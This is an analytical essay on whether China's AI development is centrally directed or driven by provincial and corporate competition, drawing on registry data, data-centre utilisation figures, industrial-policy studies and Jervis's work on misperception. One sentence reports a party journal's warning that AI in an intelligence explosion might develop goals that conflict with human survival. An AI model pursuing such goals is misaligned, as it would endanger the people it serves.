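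Khanal and his co-authors acknowledge one large limitation of their study. They write that Xi's recentralisation has greatly undermined local autonomy, and most of their documents predate both ChatGPT and the party's new commission on science and technology. Evidence from the companies is more recent.

### The model registry

Since 2023, companies have had to submit filings before offering generative AI to the public, which gives researchers an unusually good list of who is building what. *China's AI Landscape*, by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab research group, analyses more than 6,000 records up to November 2025.

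Private companies have dominated the filings every year. Among state-owned businesses, the technology group Inspur had seven models, China Telecom had five and China Mobile had three. Universities and public bodies mostly built narrow tools, such as a civil-engineering model from Tongji University. Guangxi's government information centre filed a legal model for dealings with Southeast Asia, which suggests that at least some of the region's plans became software. The big private companies built models related to their existing businesses, with Alibaba concentrating on shopping and Tencent on entertainment. The four largest technology firms all made virtual human presenters, which are useful for selling goods by live video.

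The timing of the filings also suggests market competition more than state planning. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Filings for services that used existing models surged about three months later, and filings for new models about six months later, which is roughly how long development and official review take. Companies were rushing to use R1 or to compete with it. However, Qian thinks the state may have coordinated one wave of new developers in mid-2023.

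Five provinces (Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang) account for more than 80 per cent of the activity, partly because they can afford to pay for it. Dozens of their cities offer between 500,000 and 5 million yuan for each successful filing, and some add vouchers for computing time. The Xuhui district of Shanghai raised its reward from 2 million yuan in 2023 to 5 million (about $715,000) in 2025. By comparison, the start-up MiniMax reported spending about $535,000 to rent computers to train its M1 model. Qian warns that some companies may have filed a model, or chosen a city, mainly for the money, so the totals exaggerate how much invention is going on.

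This geography weakens one of the arguments based on provincial disunity. Khanal and colleagues ranked the provinces by their ambition to lead the world in AI. Beijing came first, followed by Shanghai and Guangdong, and all three are among the five that dominate the registry. If Gansu is given the same weight as Guangdong, China appears to have little interest in global leadership, but Gansu has little effect on how good Chinese models are.

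The registry is also incomplete because it covers only services offered to the public in China. It leaves out military research, models that companies use internally, and overseas products, so any secret AGI project run by the party would not appear in Qian's data. Developers seldom file updates, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 together count as one entry, as does a hospital's chatbot. The data is therefore good for describing the industry but poor for judging the few laboratories that matter most in a race. Qian's best evidence about those laboratories is that they have specialised in different products and that few of them treat larger text models as the only path to AGI.

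The same system lets the state hold a product back. Baidu demonstrated its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 and then waited months for permission to release it.

### Whether Beijing wants AGI

People who doubt that China acts as one often also doubt that it is racing to AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on the dangers of race talk, and Kristy Loke made the case against a Chinese race to AGI in their 2025 article for the magazine The Wire China, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent and saw current methods as promising but probably inadequate. Like Sinolytics, they noted that Beijing had not made AGI a national target. They thought its leaders wanted AI to raise productivity and help the economy move beyond cheap exports.

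Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's strongest evidence was the Chinese government's response after Zhipu and DeepSeek released models in 2024 that matched Western performance. That would have been a natural time to start a crash programme, but Beijing instead put more effort into the AI+ Initiative, a policy for spreading AI through the economy. They found no sign of a Manhattan Project for AGI, and concluded that American companies were racing one another and using a supposed Chinese AGI effort to justify it.

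Later policy fits this account. According to Transformer's May 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the AI+ Initiative contains no reference to AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan that China adopted in March 2026 commits the country only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has also made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project of the American kind would need. The article relies largely on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it does not independently confirm his view, but anyone can check the policy documents.

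The article also describes an early example of the opposite claim. In 2017, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch." Altman's motive doesn't settle whether he was right. A secret project would be hard to rule out from published sources, but nine years later nobody has produced good public evidence that this one existed.

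### One set of signals, two readings

In early 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, published an imaginary debate between a "believer", who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a "sceptic", who doesn't. They agree on most of the facts, such as the Politburo's discussion of AGI in April 2023. The believer sees that discussion as a sign of new ambition. The sceptic points to a later article in the *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, which explained the ambiguous Chinese term as AI that can do several tasks. The industry ministry followed up with funding for projects whose data centres would have only 1,024 chips, and it listed AGI alongside the metaverse.

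The two sides also disagree about the significance of Chinese funding for AI. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support for AI over five years, at an event attended by every major ministry. Believers in a unified Chinese effort see this as a national commitment. Sceptics note that it comes to $28 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year then intended for Stargate, the American data-centre project. The Chinese money would also be spread over robots, new materials, biomanufacturing and low-flying aircraft, and cautious state bankers would control it.

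The most interesting disagreement between the believer and the sceptic is about chips. China added an estimated million or more AI chips in 2024, enough in principle for several clusters of 100,000, but nobody there had built one. The chips were spread across many small clusters, and much of the capacity went unused. The believer blames American export controls, which kept the best chips out of China. The sceptic says that nobody in China believed in AGI strongly enough to pool the chips. Fragmented authoritarianism may also explain it, since provinces and companies each wanted their own data centre and no one had both the authority and the wish to make them share.

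These explanations concern capability, aim and coherence respectively, and counting chips cannot show which is right. All are consistent with China having no single, centralised AGI effort in early 2025, but they have different implications for the future. If export controls were the problem, more chips would lead to larger clusters. If the problem was lack of belief, an impressive enough American model might change minds in Beijing. If provinces and firms simply would not share, the chips would stay scattered even if both of these things happened, until the leadership made them share.

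ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the better case, especially about the government, and added that the question "assumes a monolith where none exists". Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot wanted AGI, officials wanted practical uses, and investors were undecided. ChinaTalk said explicitly that the debate was about intent, not capability, but its conclusion also concerns how unified China is, and it rests on these differences in aims.

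### Does the evidence on aims bear on coherence?

Several recent commentators have dropped the idea that China is racing to AGI but still treat it as a single rival. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, argues that Beijing seeks dominance through cheap, open-weight models that other countries will adopt, and describes a strategy of control, coordination and creation. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, contrasts an America intent on building the most powerful AI with Chinese officials who are "laser-focused" on domestic use that they can monitor and steer. Both may be right about the aim, but they still describe China as a single actor, as the title of VandeHei's article shows. They leave open whether the provinces and companies share that aim.

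If more Chinese laboratories came to want AGI, the race would be more serious, but they might still refuse to share chips with one another.

A country cannot pursue a goal under one plan if its leaders have not adopted the goal, so Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's evidence counts strongly against a unified AGI programme, at least as of 2025. It is much weaker evidence about whether the leadership could create one. The officials in Manion's study ignored vague policies and obeyed clear ones, and nearly all the disorder that Zeng, Khanal and Qian describe arose under a broad instruction to develop AI. Nobody had told the provinces to build AGI, so their failure to do it together is weak evidence that they would fail if told to.

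This matters because Beijing's aims may be changing. Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", slang for believing that AGI is possible and near. In November 2026, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reported signs of a shift among Chinese companies in *Trump on superintelligence*. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist speaks matter-of-factly about AI that improves itself. The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

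That same month an article in *Qiushi*, the party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with people's expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article doesn't call for slowing down, and it may reflect only the journal's own view. But if party theorists worry about a prospect that excites the heads of Chinese laboratories, belief in AGI is spreading in China without agreement about what to do.

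ChinaTalk said it would change its assessment if the government or major investors radically centralised resources and spoke differently about AGI. The tone on AGI has begun to change. Osaji reports that the new Five-Year Plan centralises control over where data centres go, but this falls far short of deciding which laboratory gets to use them.

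## The view that Beijing steers through competition

Some observers think China's central government steers AI development by offering rewards, letting provinces and firms compete for them, and backing the winners. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, quotes an official slogan for this arrangement, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show", and calls the result "managed pluralism". If this view is right, most of the evidence of fragmentation among provinces and firms is compatible with a good deal of central control.

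### How the contest works

Farrell Gregory and Samuel Hammond describe this competition in *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, a summer 2026 essay in American Affairs. Beijing announces a priority and offers provinces money if they add some of their own. Local officials hurry to produce results their superiors can see, because that is how they get promoted. Other cities copy whatever appears to succeed. Eventually too many places are doing the same thing, and Beijing tries to reduce the number.

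The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 is one such priority. It calls for 70 per cent "deep integration" of AI with six key areas by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. In January 2026 the industry ministry and other agencies added targets for manufacturing, including 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 demonstration projects by 2027. Gregory and Hammond read these numbers more as signs of direction than as quotas, and 70 per cent integration seems hard to measure. Officials in every province have to do something about AI in their factories, but they can decide what to do.

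The National AI Industry Investment Fund started with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), and a province that wants a share usually has to commit its own money. Its officials then need results to justify the spending, so provinces compete to attract AI companies while the companies compete for investment.

Much local money goes through government guidance funds. In *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a study for the research organisation RAND, DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) put the number of these funds at more than 2,100 in 2024, up from fewer than 100 in 2014. Local funds have to invest within their own territory, so a fund in a poor province often backs a weaker company at home instead of the best one in Hangzhou, and several provinces end up paying for the same kind of project. The funds also typically last six or seven years, while many companies developing difficult technology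 need 12 to 15.

Party superiors decide whether a mayor or governor is promoted, and for a long time they looked mainly at economic growth. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how officials raised the growth figure by investing as much as possible, whether or not the investment produced anything of value. Xi has added other criteria, but DiPippo and colleagues find that growth still dominates promotions. Officials who will soon move to another post need results before they leave, so a data centre serves them better than ten years of research on algorithms. This helps to explain why Khanal and colleagues found provincial planners neglecting basic theory.

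Compute vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for renting computing power to train AI models, show how the copying works. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, encouraged them in December 2023, and Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hangzhou, Chengdu, Shandong, Henan and the city of Beijing are among the places that now issue them. They typically cover 30 to 60 per cent of the cost, and a standard voucher is worth between $140,000 and $200,000. Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million because cities compete to attract AI companies. The city of Beijing covers 40 per cent of the cost of computing on Chinese-made chips and 30 per cent on foreign ones, which also supports the national aim of replacing foreign chips.

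The thinning out has only just begun in AI. In July 2025 Xi complained that officials everywhere were choosing AI, computing power and new energy vehicles, and asked: "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" The State Council had already told provinces that January to consolidate their funds and stop duplicating projects. Trial rules from January 2026 go further. They list what the funds may and may not invest in and require annual evaluations, after which a fund with poor results may get a warning letter or less government capital. DiPippo and colleagues think it is too early to know whether the rules are improving how officials spend the money.

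### A choice Beijing has not made

In one programme the central government does more than reward the winners of a competition. The NDRC launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing" in 2022 to move computing work from the crowded coast to provinces with cheap electricity and land, using eight national hubs and ten clusters of data centres. Under the programme, a start-up in Shanghai can train its model on machines in Inner Mongolia. Guizhou, a poor, mountainous province in the south-west, has no leading AI company, but its hydroelectric power and mild climate suit data centres, and it now hosts more than 50. Gregory and Hammond present this as a success of specialisation.

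But they give two explanations for that success. In one passage, central planning "forces" western provinces to specialise. In another, provinces found useful roles without Beijing specifying them, because their resources suited them to some roles and ruled out others. Both can be partly true, since a sensible planner would put data centres where power is cheap. But if Guizhou already wanted the data centres, the programme shows little about whether Beijing can make an unwilling province comply. The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026) adds that researchers see only limited economic benefits for the area and that local debt is high. Guizhou may be serving a national plan at some cost to itself, or its officials may just want impressive buildings.

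Gregory and Hammond also think the central government has not yet decided on a single approach to AI. The heads of Moonshot and Zhipu want to reach AGI by building ever larger language models. Supporters of embodied AI expect more from robots and self-driving cars. Perhaps the most influential group sees AI as something like electricity, whose benefits will go mainly to those who find good uses for it. The state supports all three approaches.

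This makes "orchestration", the word in the essay's title, a weaker claim than it sounds. Chinese officials are coordinating money, electricity and the location of data centres, but they have not agreed on what all of it is for, which strategic coherence also requires. Because Beijing has not chosen one AI strategy and told the provinces to follow it, nobody has yet seen how the system would respond if it did.

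### Involution

*Neijuan*, or involution, is the Chinese term for competition so intense that rivals exhaust themselves for little gain. In *Forged in a Knife Fight*, Lin (2026), a former CIA analyst, applies the term to AI and reaches a very different conclusion from Gregory and Hammond's. Lin argues that market forces are driving China's progress as much as the state is, and that the two often pull in different directions.

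His first example is price competition. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 per cent. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days, and many middle-sized firms could not survive at the new prices. Two years later DeepSeek announced a permanent 75 per cent cut for its V4-Pro model. Companies also poach one another's researchers, sometimes with offers worth millions. This is easy because all the leading laboratories are within a two-hour flight of each other. Finally, provincial governments finance rival AI champions, each hoping to take credit for the next DeepSeek.

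Lin cites Gregory and Hammond's essay on provincial competition and the study by Khanal and colleagues, so the accounts share some facts. But Gregory and Hammond see a central government that uses rivalry for its own ends, while Lin sees one "struggling to impose coherence" on some 5,100 AI firms. He also attributes chip smuggling and the distillation of American models to commercial desperation, though an American official might suspect that Beijing ordered them.

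State and market diverge most clearly over computing power. Beijing limits imports of American chips in the hope of steering companies towards Huawei's, but there aren't enough Chinese chips. The Chinese commentary account 赛格大道 (2026) estimates in *全国500座智算中心* that the most advanced production lines at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, can make about 2.6 million AI chips a year, against demand for more than 4.2 million. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have therefore gone abroad for computing power, although the state's "Western Computing" plan was meant to locate it in western China. ByteDance alone has invested more than $2.1 billion in the Malaysian state of Johor.

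The price wars are harder to interpret. They ruin profits, and in the new Five-Year Plan, Beijing tells authorities to correct "involution-style competition". But they also make AI very cheap for the factories, hospitals and government offices that are meant to adopt it under the AI+ Initiative. It is therefore unclear from a 99 per cent price cut alone whether Beijing is pleased or alarmed.

### Idle data centres

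Local competition has produced a lot of unused computing power. China had more than 500 AI computing centres in operation by June 2026, and nearly 400 more in planning or construction, according to 赛格大道. In 2025 customers used 1.4 billion of the roughly 3.8 billion hours of chip time the centres could have supplied, or 36.8 per cent. A research institute belonging to the server maker Inspur estimates average use at about 30 per cent. In one western computing park, operators had filled less than a fifth of the racks in a new hall built for 100,000 Chinese chips.

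The article blames mismatched incentives. Higher authorities judge local officials on how much they invest, how many racks they install and how many petaflops they can announce, while AI companies care about the price of an hour of chip time and the cost of answering a user's question. So officials keep building data centres in smaller and smaller places. One county in Shandong planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reported that towns and counties were winning new data centres at the expense of some major cities, amid fears of overbuilding.

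Not all of the idleness comes from rivalry, however. Huxiu's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) points out that many local governments planned their centres in 2023 and 2024, when they expected companies to train large models of their own. Most customers instead wanted to run or adjust existing models. Many of the centres also use Chinese chips, which lack the mature software that engineers know from Nvidia. Bad forecasts and American export controls would have left some machines idle even if the country had been perfectly coordinated.

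The same article criticises a widely quoted estimate in a JPMorgan report that 80 per cent of Chinese data centres may be idle, because the figure mixes ordinary data centres with those built for AI. "Utilisation" can also mean several things, such as how many racks contain equipment or how hard the chips are working. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, go further and call the belief that China's data centres are empty a lazy assumption. They tracked more than 1,000 facilities with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts, more than they count in Europe, the Middle East and Africa together. The largest customer leases about a fifth of the national total.

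These findings are consistent if the busy and idle machines mostly belong to different owners. Alibaba's Eddie Wu says that almost no chips in his company's cloud are idle, and the big technology firms are concentrating in a few places such as Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, which has cheap power and is close to Beijing. According to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026), the industry manager Zheng Zheng told a Shanghai conference in November that surplus and shortage exist at the same time. A foreign analyst who adds up every announced petaflop will therefore overestimate what Chinese laboratories can use, but reading only about empty halls would lead the analyst to underestimate Alibaba.

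Waste on this scale is poor evidence of a single planned effort. It doesn't refute the idea that Beijing steers through competition, because that idea predicts a good deal of waste. But if success shows that Beijing's method works and waste is part of the method, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the idea.

### Steering or hindsight

*Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025) provides the best statistical evidence on the question. Fang, Li and Lu used language models to read more than 3 million documents that central, provincial and city governments issued between 2000 and 2022, and identified about 770,000 industrial policies. They had several models answer the most important questions to catch invented answers, and checked a random sample by hand.

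They found that cities tend to follow higher levels of government in choosing which industries to support, especially when city leaders face fierce competition for promotion. This tendency weakened until 2013, then began to strengthen at about the time Xi started to recentralise power. This pattern is difficult to explain if Beijing merely takes credit for whatever the provinces do. Policy tools spread the other way, with richer cities trying out new kinds of support that other cities and higher levels of government later adopt. So Beijing largely chooses the industries and local officials work out how to help them, much as the steering view predicts.

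Copying between cities works less well than the theory requires. Fang and colleagues found that cities that imitated a pioneer's choice of industry often gained nothing, and sometimes did worse. Late adopters were worse at choosing industries and tools, and more likely to copy the government above them. Officials who moved to a new city tended to bring their old city's policies, whether or not those policies suited the new one. Industrial policies clearly led more firms to enter the favoured industries, but their connection with productivity was mixed. The study covers all industries and ends in 2022, so it is a guide to how the system usually works, not to what has happened in AI since ChatGPT.

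Schindowski, Groenewegen-Lau and Zenglein (2026), in *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages*, looked for evidence of design in central government documents since 2006. They conclude that officials set up programmes so that firms compete for state-controlled resources in "a tournament-like system", whose winners get better access to things such as capital, land, energy and data. This is good evidence that Beijing intends to steer, but it can't show that the steering works, because the researchers did not measure the programmes' effects. They also set aside most independent local initiatives, reasoning that local officials have other aims, such as protecting jobs.

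Success stories are weak evidence too, because Beijing often increases its support for an industry that is already doing well. DiPippo and colleagues warn that the results may therefore reflect "reinforcement rather than creation". Beijing seems to have done more to reinforce than to create the success of DeepSeek, China's best-known laboratory. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, the surge in model filings that Qian recorded followed its R1 release, and the state fund invested after the company was already famous.

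Cases in which Beijing and local officials want different things would provide better evidence. Xi's complaint of July 2025 is one such case, and early signs suggest it has had little effect. The financial news group Yicai found AI in 119 of the plans that China's 293 prefecture-level cities drew up for 2026 to 2030, so officials did not rush to drop it. However, without a similar count for the previous plans, we cannot tell whether this is fewer than before, and some of the nearly 400 unfinished computing centres must have been under way before Xi spoke.

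The party then tried to change what officials want. From February to July 2026 it ran a campaign aimed at leading officials from county level upwards. China Policy's *practising a correct view of political performance* describes the campaign as recalibrating officials' incentives towards long-term results that match central policy. Chen (2026), in *China's pivot from GDP obsession sparks cadre confusion, testing local governance*, found governors and mayors trying to reconcile vague new criteria with growth targets that were still in force.

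The case that Beijing steers deliberately will be much stronger if local leaders start to get promoted after turning down fashionable projects, or if funds with bad evaluations lose their capital. Building fewer new data centres would not be enough evidence by itself. Local governments' income from land sales has collapsed since 2020, so they may stop building because they have run out of money, which outside observers could easily mistake for obedience.

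### Why a divided field can still be strong

Thorbecke, an opinion columnist, thinks ruthless competition at home has given Chinese AI "momentum more powerful than industrial policy". Nobody has measured which matters more, but there are good reasons to think rivalry helps. DiPippo and colleagues argue that in electric cars, batteries and solar equipment, the duplication that Beijing now calls waste also produced the speed, scale and low costs that made Chinese firms competitive worldwide.

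*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI. The American frontier is largely a contest among three companies, while dozens of Chinese firms release competitive models, so China can stay competitive even if one or two of them fail badly. New competitors also come from unexpected industries. Xiaomi, which makes phones and household goods, released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0, which it had trained entirely on Chinese chips, and was in OpenRouter's top three by the end of the month.

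Bendor and Hammond's arithmetic about parallel teams applies here, with the same caution that the teams may not be independent. A hedge fund, a university spin-off and a food-delivery company are likely to make different mistakes, which raises the chance that at least one of them succeeds. But they learn from the same open-weight models and share a limited supply of chips, so a shortage would hurt them all at once.

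Rivalry helps most where many firms can try something at modest cost. It helps less with basic research, which Lin considers the weak point of involution, since a company fighting a price war has little money for research that may pay off in ten years. It probably does the most harm in training the largest models, which requires many chips working together. Gregory and Hammond estimate that all of Guizhou's data centres together have about as much AI computing power as 47,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of what xAI has at its Colossus site in Memphis.

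A more unified China may be a weaker competitor in cheap models and practical uses, contrary to what race narratives tend to assume. Research cited by DiPippo and colleagues suggests that centralisation under Xi has made local officials more obedient but less willing to experiment, at a measurable economic cost. But for a single enormous training run, the most useful thing Beijing could do might be to take chips from less successful laboratories and give them to one.

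## Why outsiders see more coordination than there is

Observers who disagree about China's AI effort mostly cite the same provincial plans, investment funds and data centres. Some see one national programme, and others see officials and companies scrambling for money. Either group could be wrong, but Robert Jervis gave reasons to expect outsiders to see a plan where there isn't one more often than they miss a real one.

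### Jervis's ninth hypothesis

Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, lists mistakes that governments tend to make about one another's intentions. The ninth is that they see the behaviour of others as "more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is". They underestimate how much of another government's behaviour comes from bargaining, misunderstandings among its own officials, or subordinates who ignore instructions.

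Jervis argues that outsiders see too much coordination mainly because they know little about how another government makes policy. They see the finished policy and look for a rational purpose behind it, even though they know that such an explanation would not fit their own government's policies. An American official who sat through months of argument over a chip regulation remembers which agency won and what it conceded, but reads a Chinese regulation as a finished text and asks what China is trying to achieve.

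People also fit too many events into one pattern because they dislike admitting that their theory cannot explain a particular incident. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, on the day Donald Trump returned to office and, as Transformer notes, revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. The date may have been a message or a coincidence, but anyone who already believes in a directed Chinese effort will be tempted to see a message.

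One of Jervis's historical examples is a dispute over Samoa in the late 1880s, which the United States and Germany were trying to settle while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying orders and that the other side's actions were official policy, so each became more suspicious of the other. Leaders can evidently overestimate their own control over their agents as well as a rival's.

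Such a misreading can also help end a crisis. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis writes that the US Navy's unauthorised harassment of Soviet submarines in 1962 probably helped convince Soviet leaders that the confrontation over Cuba was too dangerous to continue. If so, they were responding to a signal President Kennedy had not sent.

Jervis developed the idea in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), where he called it the perception of centralization. According to Yuqi's reading notes on the book, *preception and misperception in IP* (2021), Jervis thought states outside an alliance overestimate its solidarity more than its members do, and that hostile blocs overestimate each other's unity. The notes also list among the consequences an "illusory incompatibility", in which two sides think their aims conflict when they don't.

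### Unions and political parties

Jervis pointed out that people make the same mistake within one country. Robert Blake, Herbert Shepard and Jane Mouton, who studied conflict in industry, noted that in a labour dispute managers may wrongly believe that the union's international office controls the other side, while union members may wrongly believe that the company's headquarters does. Charles Clapp, in a 1963 book on members of Congress, found that Democrats and Republicans in the House each tended to see the other party as more disciplined and united.

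Jervis's most persuasive example is the one from Congress, because it doesn't depend on measuring how united either party was. If Democrats think Republicans are the more united party, and Republicans think Democrats are, at least one of them must be wrong. The example also shows that the mistake doesn't require a foreign language or a secretive government. Members of the House work in the same building, but they know their own party's quarrels better than the other's.

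Outsiders see even less of the bargaining in China, where the party discourages public dissent and publishes agreed texts. Jervis's argument therefore suggests that outsiders will overestimate Chinese unity by more than Democrats overestimate Republican unity. But the same secrecy would hide a real central command, so outsiders have reason to be less sure how unified China is.

### Whom outsiders hear from

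Jervis's tenth hypothesis is that a government tends to mistake the position of another country's foreign ministry for that of the whole government, because it learns most of what it knows about that government from the ministry. In 1918 the Allied governments wrongly believed that Japan was ready to intervene in Siberia without American consent, partly because their ambassadors had talked mostly with the foreign minister, Motono, who belonged to a minority that favoured doing so. Jervis thought America's NATO allies might likewise have overestimated Washington's commitment to the MLF, a proposed nuclear force that the allies would share, because they dealt mainly with its supporters.

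Overestimating a rival's coordination can also make the rival look less dangerous than it is. States that relied on German diplomats to learn about Nazi foreign policy were often misled because most of those diplomats either didn't know Hitler's plans or disliked them. The German and Japanese governments sometimes lied to their own ambassadors so that the ambassadors would deceive others more convincingly.

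Foreigners learn about Chinese AI from whoever is easiest to hear. Someone who listens to the founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot will hear a lot about AGI and may assume that the party agrees, as the Jamestown Foundation did when it cited Eddie Wu of Alibaba. Someone who reads government documents will hear from officials whose job is to announce a common direction. Zilan Qian's data on registered models mostly shows companies looking for customers. Each source is accurate about the people it covers, but none covers the whole country.

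Jervis's eleventh hypothesis is that leaders overestimate their influence on another government when it does what they want. When it does something they dislike, they usually attribute this to its own motives, and if the action hurts them, they tend to think the harm was intended. Jervis took an example from the diplomat and historian George Kennan. American representatives in Russia protested to the new Bolshevik government about several of its actions, and when it changed course, they concluded that their protests had worked. They knew much more about their own protests than about the other pressures on the Bolsheviks.

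The CIA's *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* (1999) describes a similar pattern in the peace negotiations between Egypt and Israel in 1978 and 1979. Israelis attributed Egypt's willingness to sign a treaty to its failing economy and Israel's military strength, while Egyptians attributed it to their own love of peace. When they discussed Israeli concessions, the explanations were reversed.

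Americans can make the same mistake about cheap Chinese models. Osaji treats these models as part of Beijing's strategy for dominance, but they also result partly from chip shortages that American export controls help cause. Americans who overlook this will see the models as purely a Chinese plan.

### How well researchers have tested the idea

Few researchers, if any, have tested the ninth hypothesis directly. Jervis supported it with examples in 1968, and his 1976 book relies on nineteenth- and twentieth-century European history. Yuqi thinks the book explains how misperceptions arise better than it shows how regularly they occur.

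A proper test of whether outsiders overestimate coordination would compare how coordinated a government was with how coordinated outsiders thought it was, but both are hard to measure. According to a summary on adambrown.info of Jervis's later work on war and misperception, comparative case studies are the obvious method, but they leave the question of what to compare the perceptions with. Later knowledge is not quite a fair standard because, as Jervis observed in 1968, the evidence available at the time may support the wrong view as well as it supports the right one, or better. Historians also have more reason to write about misjudgments that ended badly than about the many occasions when a foreign ministry judged its neighbour correctly.

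Laboratory experiments support parts of the argument. Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards, some with the suit colours reversed. People took longer to recognise the altered cards and at first often mistook them for normal ones. Once something had partly confirmed a person's guess, almost nothing could change it. The experiment shows that people see what they expect, which explains why a belief in a unified rival would last, but not why people would expect unity in the first place.

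Later research bears more on the eleventh hypothesis. PsyPost's *Study finds people overestimate their own country's contribution to World War II* reports that 6,185 students in 35 countries tended to overestimate their own country's contribution to world history. The Psychologist describes research in which people did this even for invented territories, so national pride can't be the whole explanation. People seem to give too much weight to the place they know best. The effect shrank when researchers listed the alternatives as separate regions instead of presenting them as one. Asking separately about the industry ministry, Shanghai, DeepSeek and Huawei, instead of about "China", may be worth trying for the same reason, although the experiments measured credit for achievements and not judgments of unity.

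The CIA took up Jervis's idea in its training material. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles that Heuer wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986. He warned that an analyst who assumes central direction will read too much into remarks by officials who may be speaking only for themselves. Such an analyst will also mistake inconsistent policy for trickery when the cause is weak leadership or bargaining between agencies. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't independently confirm Jervis's idea, because Heuer cites Jervis for both the tendency and the historical examples.

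Heuer's broader explanation is that most intelligence analysts work like historians, turning fragments into a coherent story, and a story in which somebody intended the outcome is more coherent than one full of accidents. During the Second World War, Londoners found patterns in where German bombs fell and used them to decide where to live. Later analysis showed that the bombs had fallen almost at random. The Germans had presumably meant to hit particular targets, but their plans changed and they often missed. An observer can therefore be right that a rival has intentions but wrong to infer them from the results.

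By Heuer's reasoning, people who know a country well should make this mistake less often, since they know more about the pressures on its officials. But specialists on Chinese AI disagree. Hannas and his colleagues see a sustained national effort, while Zeng sees local governments pursuing their own aims. Both work from Chinese sources, so ignorance of China can't explain the disagreement.

Specialists also make mistakes. When Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969, CIA experts on the Soviet Union thought the Chinese were being provocative, and the agency's experts on China blamed the Russians. Each group had absorbed the point of view of the country it studied. Allison and Zelikow open *Essence of Decision* with a passage in which Alexis de Tocqueville observes that people who watch politics from outside look for general causes, while those in the middle of it attribute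 everything to particular incidents. He presumed that "both are equally deceived". Researchers who get most of their information from local officials and company managers may therefore see too little direction in China. Jervis's hypothesis makes the impression of a single plan weaker evidence that one exists, but it can't show that there is no plan.

### A worked example

An impressive display of unity may prove little, as an example with invented numbers shows. An analyst is trying to decide whether a rival's central government directs its AI effort or whether local governments are just chasing central funds, and starts by giving each explanation a 50 per cent chance.

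The central government then announces an AI strategy, and within a year many provinces publish AI plans. The analyst thinks this was 95 per cent likely if the effort is directed. But it was also 85 per cent likely if the provinces are after money, since publishing a plan is cheap and may attract funds. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, tells the analyst to multiply the odds by the ratio of these two likelihoods:

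odds = (0.50 / 0.50) × (0.95 / 0.85) ≈ 1.12

Odds of 1.12 to 1 are a probability of about 53 per cent, so the wave of plans has moved the estimate by only three points. The wave looks like a nation acting as one, but nearly the same wave would have occurred if no one had directed it.

Next the analyst learns that many of the plans came before the announcement, as Zeng found in China. Suppose this was 20 per cent likely under central direction and 70 per cent likely if the provinces were acting for themselves. Then:

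odds ≈ 1.12 × (0.20 / 0.70) ≈ 0.32

The probability falls to about 24 per cent. The dates affect the estimate far more than the number of plans does, because the two explanations predict different dates.

The result depends heavily on the figures. An analyst who began at 80 per cent would end at about 56 per cent. One who suspected that the early plans had followed some earlier central order, as Guangdong's may have done, might raise the 20 per cent to 50 and end at about 44 per cent instead of 24. The example also leaves out the possibility that the centre deliberately makes the provinces compete for its money. If it does, we would expect both the rush of plans and some local plans that came first, so neither would count for much against that possibility.

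The error that Jervis describes would lower the 85 per cent figure in this calculation. Suppose the analyst doesn't consider that funding could make the provinces act alike, and so gives the wave of plans only a 20 per cent chance without central direction. The estimate then rises from 50 to 83 per cent, even though the arithmetic is correct.

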